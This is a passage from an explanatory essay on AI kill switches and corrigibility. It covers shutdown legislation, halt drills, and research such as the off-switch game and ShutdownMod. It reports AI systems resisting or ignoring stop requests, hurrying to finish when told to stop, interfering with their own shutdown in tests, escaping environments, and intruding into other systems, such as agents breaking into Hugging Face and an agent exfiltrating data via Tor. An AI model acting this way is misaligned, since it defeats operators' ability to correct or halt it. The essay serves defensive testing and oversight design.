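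It led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, which California's Government Operations Agency prepared with the state's emergency office and outside experts. The agency recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. This is close to the check a deployer needs, but one demonstration would be out of date after the next behaviour change, so a law would have to specify when developers must repeat it.

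The report also proposes letting state officials order a shutdown themselves, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Anadolu news agency. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, before a judge reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it temporarily.

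All of this was still a proposal in late November. It needs legislation, and California's legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### The bills in Congress

Two federal proposals differ on who should be able to order an AI system shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security. Developers would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use or shut the system down completely. This range of options matters because a deployer might be able to keep working during a partial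 stop.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's two tests for coverage. The computing used for training must have cost more than $100 million, and a company that provides the system to others must have had revenue of $500 million or more from it in the previous year. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day.

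Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began inside a test using a model OpenAI had not released.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection blocked that faster route but did not defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

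Neither proposal had become law by late November, and the Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu wanted his bill passed before then, and that Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also hoped for bipartisan AI legislation in that period. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the incoming Democratic majorities will push for rules on frontier models, but says the scope and timing of any law are uncertain under divided government.

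A government can also set terms as a customer. In September, Oregon's governor ordered work on safeguards for the state's AI purchases, including possible kill switches. A private deployer could likewise write a right to have the system stopped into its contract, without waiting for a law.

### Whether the state should be able to order a shutdown

Supporters of a state power argue that companies may not shut down their own systems. A company that does so loses revenue and customers, while much of the harm it prevents would fall on other people. According to CalMatters, California's power is meant for cases where a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Independent auditors may not be enough, since a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Perez adds that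 the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running.

Companies do sometimes stop their own systems. Of the 241 stops in Perez's incidents, 76 came from private decisions, such as withdrawing a product, more than from any other mechanism. Government agencies ordered 58 and courts 41. We can't tell from these figures how many of the 972 unstopped systems a company refused to stop, so they don't settle the argument.

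Aviation provides a precedent for the state's power to suspend a system. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. It let aircraft already in the air land first. But the agency was slow to use this power. It acted two days after China's regulator and was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so.

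Opponents worry about overreach. Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. The cost and revenue tests in Lieu's bill largely address this concern, since few systems would meet them. They don't address Kennedy's objection to any government being in charge of the switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Kennedy's objection and reports that Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and urged continuous automated monitoring instead.

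People who fear misuse can point to a recent example. In June, the US government used export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two models, without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness in its safeguards was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. This is more an argument for a better law than against any state power, and California's evidence standard and court review go some way towards such a law.

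Court review can't undo all the damage, however. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban as too sweeping, but the government replaced it with another that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Under California's proposal, a mistaken shutdown would likewise do some damage before a judge could stop it.

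The objection that matters most to deployers is the disruption a shutdown would cause. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work could stop overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expected smaller companies to suffer more, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. A shutdown can also be dangerous. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train, following railway instructions. Nobody restarted another engine to supply the air brakes, and the train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. An outside official who orders a model shut down may know even less than those firefighters did about what depends on it.

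Officials could use the proposed powers only in emergencies far larger than a wrong payment, so none of them would help the clerk with one. But officials could use them to take away the model her agent runs on. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its model down in June, according to an Axios report that Perez cites. Her company's list should therefore also name the person who pays the suppliers by hand if that happens.

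## Testing whether the system stops in time

A clerk with full authority can still fail to protect the company if the agent pays suppliers faster than she can react, or if some of its work continues after she presses the button. The deployer can measure both, but first it has to know what keeps running after each way of stopping the agent.

### What carries on after each kind of stop

The narrowest stop is to reject one payment. The agent keeps working, so if it has misread all of a supplier's invoices, it will soon make another wrong payment. It may also resubmit the rejected payment under a new reference. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes such workarounds among 35 ways in which people can lose control of an AI agent that writes code inside an AI laboratory. Its method of hazard analysis covers accidents caused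 by interactions between working parts, as well as by broken parts. The list is a good source of things to test, but it doesn't show how often any of them happens. The researchers worked from public documents, had language models propose and group the failures, and did not confirm that any of them occurs in practice.

Pausing a function is broader. If the clerk pauses payments, the agent can still read invoices and prepare transfers. Payments already in a queue may still go out, because the queue is often a separate program that the pause doesn't affect. When the clerk lifts the pause, all the transfers the agent prepared during it may also go out at once.

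The company can also withdraw the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and digital passes it uses to log in to other systems. This can work even when the agent no longer responds. But many passes stay valid for a fixed time, and a service that doesn't check for cancelled passes will accept one until it expires. If the new version makes 40 payments a minute, it can finish the day's 400 payments in ten minutes, well before an hour-long pass expires. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire quickly, so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity". The agent also needs its own credentials, because if it uses the clerk's login, withdrawing that login locks her out just when she needs to cancel payments.

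Cutting network access stops the agent from reaching the bank, whatever credentials it holds. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends being able to do this. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

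The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than ending the agent's own process. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and disconnect it from the servers that run its model. Without the model, the agent's program can't get new decisions, though it may still finish steps it has already received. The NCSC also advises keeping the agent's program, its supporting systems and the model on separate infrastructure where possible, which makes it easier to cut off one and leave the others running. If the agent sends its logs over the network connection being cut, the organisation loses sight of the agent when it most needs to watch it.

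Halting all instances means ending every running copy of the agent's program. A copy may have started other programs that continue after it ends, and the agents to which it delegated work may run on another company's platform, where the command doesn't reach them. Carlucci and colleagues also list commands that go to the wrong copy, and copies that have moved to a server the controller doesn't know about. An abrupt halt can also do damage. If the agent deletes a supplier's old bank details before it enters the new ones, a halt between the two steps leaves no bank details on file for the supplier.

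The broadest measure is to restore an earlier version, which brings back the old behaviour but not the old data. Bank details that the new version changed stay changed, and any notes it left in memory may influence the old version. Restoring can also be slow. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the previous GPT-4o. The deployer should therefore halt the agent first and keep it halted until the old version is restored.

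None of these measures can recall a payment the bank has already accepted. An opinion article in Gulf News uses the same example and notes that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, complete or still possible to stop. The clerk needs to know in advance how long the bank can still cancel a transfer.

### Requirements for shutdown and rollback

Carlucci and colleagues also set requirements for keeping a system possible to shut down or return to an earlier version. The system must never come to depend on anything that prevents a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If it does, it must detect the problem and restore both abilities before the AI takes any further action that matters for safety. If being unable to stop the AI has already caused the company losses, the company must stop it by other means, such as cutting the network, revoking credentials or ending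 the program at the server level. It must then remove the dependency before using the system again.

Suppose the update to the payments agent converts the supplier records into a format that the old version can't read. The button still works, but the company can no longer return to the old version. Under the second requirement, the agent would have to stop paying suppliers until somebody found a way to convert the records back. The most direct way to discover this problem before release is to rehearse the rollback on a copy of the records that the new version has converted.

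Dependencies can also be organisational. If everyone who knew how to pay suppliers by hand has left, the company can't do without the agent for long, and people will hesitate to switch it off.

The requirements treat rollback and shutdown alike, which seems too strict for a payments agent. A company that can reliably halt the agent and make payments by hand for a week can do without the old version for that long. Keeping the old version is little help if the company can't halt the agent.

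### How many payments go out

The number of payments the agent sends before it halts is the number it sends per minute multiplied by the minutes spent noticing, deciding and halting. Suppose the clerk takes 90 seconds to notice a problem and 60 seconds to decide what to do, and the agent takes another 30 seconds to halt, for a total of three minutes. Suppose also that the company can accept at most 10 payments from a faulty agent. Every payment sent in those three minutes counts towards that limit, because nobody knows which ones are wrong until someone has checked them.

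| Situation | Payments a minute | Time until the halt | Payments sent | Within the limit of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2 | 3 minutes | 6 | Yes |
| After the update | 40 | 3 minutes | 120 | No |
| After the update, if the clerk reacted instantly | 40 | 30 seconds | 20 | No |
| After the update, with a cap on speed | 3 | 3 minutes | 9 | Yes |

The button works as well as before, but it can no longer keep the loss within the limit. At 40 payments a minute, the agent reaches the limit in 15 seconds. Halting alone takes 30 seconds, so more training for the clerk wouldn't solve the problem.

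A cap of three payments a minute makes the button useful again. The day's 400 payments would still take only about two and a quarter hours, compared with three hours and twenty minutes under the old version. The cap should apply at the gateway, the program that passes all payments to the bank, so that it limits all the agents' combined payments. If the main agent handed the work to five others, each with its own cap of three a minute, 45 payments would go out before the halt.

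The cap leaves a margin of only 20 seconds, so it shouldn't be based on average times. If the clerk needs four minutes to notice on a bad day, the whole response takes five and a half minutes and 16 payments go out. The cap would then have to be below two a minute. The update may also have made her slower to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports an earlier NCSC warning that problems can be harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review. In 90 seconds the old version made three payments and the new one makes sixty. The deployer therefore has to measure her noticing time again, with the new version running at the speed it will have in use.

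These times apply only when someone is watching. If the agent goes wrong on Friday evening, the clerk may not notice until Monday morning, and no practical cap would keep the loss to 10 payments. The NCSC suggests that organisations might at first run agents only during office hours, then add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

Another solution is to hold every payment for five minutes before sending it to the bank. The new version would queue 120 payments in the three minutes before the halt, but none would reach the bank as long as the stop also froze the queue. The delay hardly matters for invoices, but it would be a serious problem for a system that approves card payments while customers wait at the till.

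Carlucci and colleagues allow both solutions. They require the time for detection and intervention to be shorter than the system's "operational velocity", and if it isn't, the system must slow down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. Their wording compares a time with a speed, so a tester needs a loss limit, like the 10 payments here, to turn the requirement into a pass-or-fail test.

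Some current arrangements are much slower than three minutes. In the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, the delay between the end of an agent's interaction and human review appears to be around 30 minutes. An agent can work alone for hours before that delay begins, so a person may not see an early mistake until much later. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This default is sensible because the activity pauses if nobody answers, but it could let the payments agent make 90 payments even with the cap.

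Automatic stops save the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do. OpenAI aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). In the payments office, the gateway could refuse all further transfers after three in a row to accounts that someone had changed that day. But this rule would catch only the patterns its designers thought of. The company would still need the clerk to catch the others, and she would still need the cap.

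### The halt drill

A drill can measure these times and show whether the agent stops. Unlike the unannounced exercise for authority, the drill follows the payments to the bank. The team can run it on a copy of the system connected to a test account, as long as the copy has the same speed, tools and delegated agents as the live version.

1. The team writes down the loss limit and everything that should stop.
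2. It runs the agent at full load, in the middle of a batch and with delegated agents at work.
3. It plants a fault at a moment the clerk doesn't know, and starts the clock when the first wrong payment leaves.
4. The clerk notices, decides and stops the agent without help, while an observer records the time of each step.
5. The team stops the clock when the last payment reaches the test bank, even if the screen showed "stopped" earlier.
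6. It keeps watching for longer than the longest delay in the system. If a pass lasts an hour and a scheduled job runs at midnight, it watches until the next morning.
7. It compares the bank's list of payments with the agent's, and accounts for each one as sent, cancelled or never sent.
8. It restarts the agent and checks that no supplier gets the same payment twice.

Starting the clock at the alert leaves out the time before it, when wrong payments may already be going out. Testers are often tempted to start there because alerts have an exact time.

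The drill relies on the bank's records because the agent's own screen can mislead. Gulf News warns that the problem could seem to be over because the dashboard is quiet, while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. For the same reason, the observer should use logs from outside the agent. The NCSC recommends collecting access logs, network traffic and records from proxies (servers that relay an agent's connections), as well as the agent's own transcripts. It also recommends making logs unalterable where possible.

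An incident in July 2026 shows why the outside view matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an agent when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. It found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access. The team responded quickly, but the proposal was already on GitHub, where stopping the evaluations couldn't remove it. The response time also doesn't include how long the agent had been acting before the alert.

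### What a clean record proves

If the stop fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the team can claim a failure rate under 1 per cent at that confidence level (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

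Fewer trials support only weaker claims. A company that runs a full drill every month for a year and passes all twelve can claim only that the stop fails less than about 22 per cent of the time. (The rule of three gives 25 per cent, which is slightly too high because there are so few trials.) A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a claim of under 1 per cent to about 470. If a team then repaired the fault, it would have to start counting again because the system had changed.

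Three hundred trials are realistic for the technical part. A script can start the agent on a copy, stop it and check the test bank, and at two minutes a trial it would finish in ten hours. Nobody can put the clerk through 300 surprise drills. The deployer may therefore be able to say that the agent halts on command more than 99 per cent of the time, but know far less about whether the clerk will give the command. It should report the two results separately, because the scripted trials would dominate a combined success rate.

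The trials also have to resemble real emergencies. Stopping an idle agent 300 times is close to repeating one test. The script should stop the agent while it is running at full speed, while it is changing bank details, while other agents are working on tasks it delegated, and halfway through multi-step operations.

### Test intervals and updates

A stop can break between tests without anybody noticing, because nobody uses it in the meantime. The engineers who design protective equipment such as emergency valves, a field called functional safety, have a simple formula for this:

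average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2

Here λ is the rate at which hidden faults appear, and *T* is the time between tests. On average a fault appears halfway between two tests, so it lasts for half an interval before the next test finds it. If a hidden fault appears once every ten years on average (λ = 0.1 a year), a yearly test gives an average failure probability of 5 per cent (0.1 × 1 ÷ 2). A monthly test reduces it to about 0.4 per cent (0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2).

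The formula holds for a single device with rare faults that appear at a steady rate. It also assumes that the test finds every fault and that someone repairs it at once. A monthly test that only checks whether the button lights up would not bring the probability down to 0.4 per cent.

The assumption of a steady fault rate fails when the system's behaviour changes, because the update that changes it can also break the stop. If the company tests the stop every 1 March and an update disables it on 2 March, the stop stays broken until the following March. Suppose the provider releases an update every month and one in twenty disables the stop. With yearly testing, the stop would be out of order about a quarter of the time, compared with 5 per cent under the formula. The company can prevent most of this by running the drill before each release. It should also keep the monthly test, because expired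 logins and moved servers can disable the stop between updates.

The rule of three has the same weakness, because its 300 trials describe only the version the team tested. If the old agent never delegated work, none of those trials tested what happens to delegated agents after a stop. Carlucci and colleagues describe a related problem with monitoring. When a laboratory replaces a model, the agent's behaviour can change overnight while the monitoring remains adjusted to the old model. In the payments office, that would affect the 90 seconds the clerk needs to notice a problem.

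Some test results still count after an update. Whether the bank refuses payments from a blocked account doesn't depend on the agent's model, so earlier tests of that block remain valid if the bank and the connection are unchanged. This is a good reason to put at least one stop outside the agent, especially for a system that changes often. Any stop that relies on the agent's own program or on the model's cooperation needs new trials.

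### Systems without a single switch

Many people who work on AI and security doubt that a kill switch is feasible. Axios points out that very capable AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Jason Rebholz, co-founder of Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet everywhere.

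They are right about a switch that would stop a model everywhere. As Gulf News notes, a provider's control over its own service doesn't automatically extend to copies that others run independently. But the payments company only needs to stop its own agent from paying people. Every payment goes through one gateway and one bank, so the company can stop the payments at either point, however many computers the agent runs on.

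Rebholz recommends this more local approach, in which companies control their own agents and keep other people's agents out. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert, another security company, suggests listing all agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each workload an identity whose access the company can revoke. Sherlock would route agents through a gateway that monitors for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in requests. All three work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have an interest in recommending more security, but a deployer can check their advice by testing each measure in a halt drill.

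Several stops can be safer than one if any one of them can halt the agent. If withdrawing the credentials fails 5 per cent of the time and blocking the gateway also fails 5 per cent of the time, both fail together in 0.25 per cent of cases, provided the failures are independent. They aren't independent if the clerk uses the same login for both, because both stops fail when it expires. A drill that uses both stops at once can hide a broken one, because the other still halts the agent. The team should therefore test each stop with the others switched off.

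The objection is stronger for agents whose actions don't pass through a common point. An agent that sends emails, edits documents and places orders on websites may have a separate login for each service, and the company has to cut off all of them. With six services and cut-offs that each work 95 per cent of the time, all six succeed only about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶). Agents that escape from their environment are even harder to stop, because the switches inside it may no longer work on them. In July, Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

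Restricting what an agent can reach makes both problems smaller. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default where possible and permitting only the connections an agent needs. Its four levels of network restriction range from unrestricted access to no external access, with the model running locally. The strictest level would stop the payments agent from contacting the bank directly, but the agent could still prepare a file of payments for a separate program to send. The clerk would then only need to stop that program to prevent further payments, even if the agent ignored her.

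## Testing whether the changed system still accepts correction

A block at the payment gateway works whether or not the agent complies, but many everyday corrections work only if the agent follows them. If the clerk tells it to hold one supplier's invoices during a dispute, the agent has to apply that instruction to every later batch. An update can make it less likely to do so.

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, interruption and shutdown without working against them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term and also required that the system not deceive or manipulate the people who correct it. The system should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any agents it creates must also be correctable, and for the payments agent this includes the agents it delegates work to.

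### Why a system might avoid a stop

A system that chooses its actions by how well they serve a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a survival instinct, because it will usually achieve less of that goal once someone switches it off. A payments agent with the goal of clearing all invoices by Friday will clear fewer if the clerk halts it on Thursday. Soares and colleagues argue that this holds for almost any goal.

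Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that the argument doesn't show how the system weighs them. He is disputing the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which is far more than a checker needs to assume, but his objection applies to small systems too. An agent that gives enough weight to the clerk's instructions has little reason to keep her from stopping it. The argument is therefore a reason to test the agent, but it doesn't predict the result.

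Training can teach a system to avoid interruptions even when nobody intended it to. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

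Whether interruptions affect what a robot learns to do depends on its learning algorithm. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward will follow each action. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action available at the next step, even if the robot takes a different one. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, including one that an operator forces on it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Sarsa is not safely interruptible unless its calculation replaces the forced action with one the robot would have chosen itself.

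The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite number of situations, unlimited time to explore them and a correct reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be made safe in this way. Developers now use mostly these methods when they apply reinforcement learning to language models, so the proofs don't guarantee that a retrained payments agent is safe in this way. The deployer can ask the provider how training scored sessions that people stopped. If each one counted as a failed task, the new version may have learned to avoid whatever makes the clerk intervene, for example by flagging fewer doubtful invoices.

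### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system has a reason to let a person switch it off. In the paper's model, a robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is, so the human's decision gives it information.

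Suppose the payments agent is considering a payment worth +10 to the company if right and −10 if wrong, and it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the payment is right. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the clerk never makes a mistake, she allows the right payments and blocks the wrong ones, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs 5 per cent of the time in either direction, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, which is still much better than acting at once.

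Then an update makes the agent 98 per cent sure that the payment is right.

| Agent's confidence | Clerk's error rate | Act at once | Defer to the clerk | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% | 5% | 2 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 98% | 5% | 9.6 | 9.3 | Act |

The clerk is as accurate as before, but the agent no longer has an incentive to defer to her. When gains and losses are equal, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), where *p* is the agent's confidence and *e* is the clerk's error rate. Deferring is therefore better only while *p* is below 1 − *e*. If the clerk is right 95 per cent of the time, the agent has no incentive to defer once its confidence passes 95 per cent.

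The size of the possible loss also matters. If a wrong payment cost 100 instead of 10, the agent that is 98 per cent sure would get 7.8 from acting and 9.2 from deferring, so it would again have a reason to wait for the clerk. An update that makes the agent give less weight to losses can therefore remove its incentive to defer, even if its confidence stays the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. A robot never has a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human, whereas a robot that is certain what she wants has a reason to defer only if she is perfectly rational. For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

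Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. An update that makes the robot more certain of the action's value shrinks σ², which also shrinks the term that favours deferring.

Making the robot less sure can make it more willing to accept correction, but a robot that doubts everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options the robot has. Deference also isn't always right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

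The model covers a single decision in which the human is the only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch first, look up the answer and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the system see different things. Giving the human better information can't lower the expected payoff under the best joint strategy, but it can make the system defer less often, so a better screen for the clerk may not lead the agent to leave more decisions to her.

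### When the system is wrongly confident

If the agent really is right 98 per cent of the time, acting alone brings the company slightly more on average than deferring. The danger is an update that raises the agent's confidence without making it more accurate. If only 60 per cent of its payments are right, acting brings 2 and deferring would bring 5.5, but the agent still calculates 9.6 for acting and 9.3 for deferring.

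*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such an error defeats the off-switch argument. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game, in which a system learns what people want by observing them. In Carey's example, a programming mistake reverses a sign in the system's reward function one time in ten, and half of those mistakes are harmful. In the harmful cases, the system ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, because its faulty reward function gives that action a higher reward whatever the person says. This happens 5 per cent of the time, which contributes 2.5 to the average loss. The other 95 per cent of cases bring in at most 2 each, which contributes at most 1.9 to the average gain, so the person loses on average whatever orders she gives.

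Carey then changes the system so that it always obeys the shutdown command, whatever its own estimate. The person can now earn 1 when the system works properly and 0 when it is faulty, which averages 0.9. But the protection fails if the faulty system can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should rest on as few assumptions as possible, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, because people need the mechanism most when something else in the system has gone wrong.

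According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the argument for deferring to people holds for a system that has good reason to be uncertain about its goal and correctly treats people as the source of that goal. It fails for a system that treats the goal as settled and a human veto as mere interference. Even a prompt might change an agent from the first kind to the second, for instance by stating that the payment rules are final.

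### Attempts to build in acceptance

Other researchers have tried to design systems that have no incentive to resist shutdown. The simplest way is to reward the system for shutting down when somebody presses a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues prove that the system has a reason to prevent the press if the reward is too small, and a reason to cause it if the reward is too large, perhaps by doing harm until people react. The reward has to match what the system expects to gain by continuing, and an update can change what it expects. Suppose the designers set the shutdown reward at 100, which is also what the system expects from a day's work. If a faster version expects 200, it has a reason to prevent the press, even though nobody has changed the shutdown code.

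Utility indifference recalculates a system's reward as its expectations change. Soares and colleagues found two gaps in the version they studied. The system would not give up even a small amount of reward to make sure that the agents it creates also shut down. It also evaluates its plans as though its shutdown button will not be pressed, which can lead to strange choices. For example, suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The system values watching the toss at 5, but it values building a device that presses its own button after tails at 10, because it then ignores the possibility of tails.

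Later proposals try to close such gaps. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates, and claims that this method meets four of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. An extension addresses the fifth, which concerns the agents a system creates. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes making shutdown the system's final goal. Such a system might manipulate people into switching it off, but the paper describes this risk as manageable.

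Thorstad examines a more pessimistic result from the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In 2024, Thornley proved under six assumptions that an agent able to influence its shutdown button will reliably prevent people from pressing it if the agent prefers what happens when the button isn't pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that this leaves out the request to shut down. A request is a sign that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that respects people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying one. He compares such an agent to his dog, who would rather keep what he has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

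The reply is a good argument against treating the theorem as a forecast. It also shows that an update could damage how the agent responds to a request, which everything now depends on.

One line of work building on Thornley's would remove that dependence. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that they gain nothing by prolonging a run. The agents performed close to the best possible for each run length. Thorstad objects that such an agent will still choose the shorter run about half the time when it could achieve far more in a longer one.

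### Running the same corrections on both versions

Deployers still need to run the test with any of these designs. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) compared different models, but their method also suits comparing two versions of a system. They cut off a recording of an agent at work, insert a request to stop and see what the model does next. The model can check a digital signature to confirm that the request comes from its operator. They tested seven models on three collections of programming work, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, making 63,000 tests in total.

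On average, the models failed to comply in between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of tests, depending on the collection, but individual results varied widely. Qwen 3.8 27B, an openly available model, failed in 0.9 per cent of tests on one collection and 11.7 per cent on another. On recordings of real developers' work, its failure rate reached 18.2 per cent when the request was a plain instruction to stop. Some models carried on even after confirming the signature. In most failures on two of the three collections, the model issued its next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so a tester who counted only refusals would miss these failures.

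For the payments agent, the team could take 50 recorded batches and insert each of six kinds of correction at two points in every batch, which makes 600 tests per version. Both versions should get the same recordings, prompts and settings. Suppose the old version fails 3 tests and the new one fails 12. If both versions were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker if most of the 12 failures come from one or two batches, because tests on the same batch tend to give similar results.

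Some of the corrections should come at awkward moments, such as a stop just before the last payment. Biyani and colleagues found that some models took a stop request as a reason to hurry. When Kimi K3 received a message saying that its budget was nearly spent and it must stop, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly. Some corrections also need a later check. For example, after the clerk puts a supplier on hold, the team should run the next day's batch to see whether the hold is still in place.

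Some stop requests are forged, and the agent should ignore those. A fraudster could hide one in an invoice to delay other payments. Biyani and colleagues planted such requests in files the models read, this time without a signature check. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Anthropic's Fable 5 in one. But without the check, Fable 5 also failed to obey 23 per cent of genuine requests on one collection, compared with none when it could verify them. An update that makes the payments agent less likely to act on text in invoices may therefore also make it less likely to obey the clerk. The team should report both error rates, since reducing one can increase the other.

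These tests begin when the request arrives, so they would not detect an agent that had talked the clerk out of making one. To check for this, the team can tell the agent on a test copy that the company plans to suspend it that evening. They can then compare its reports to the clerk, its logs and its permissions with those from an ordinary day.

Developers run their own correction tests and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests. Thorstad says one such result caused a stir when Anthropic released its system card for Claude 4. He also reports that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up experiment with three leading models, so a deployer's prompt can affect the outcome.

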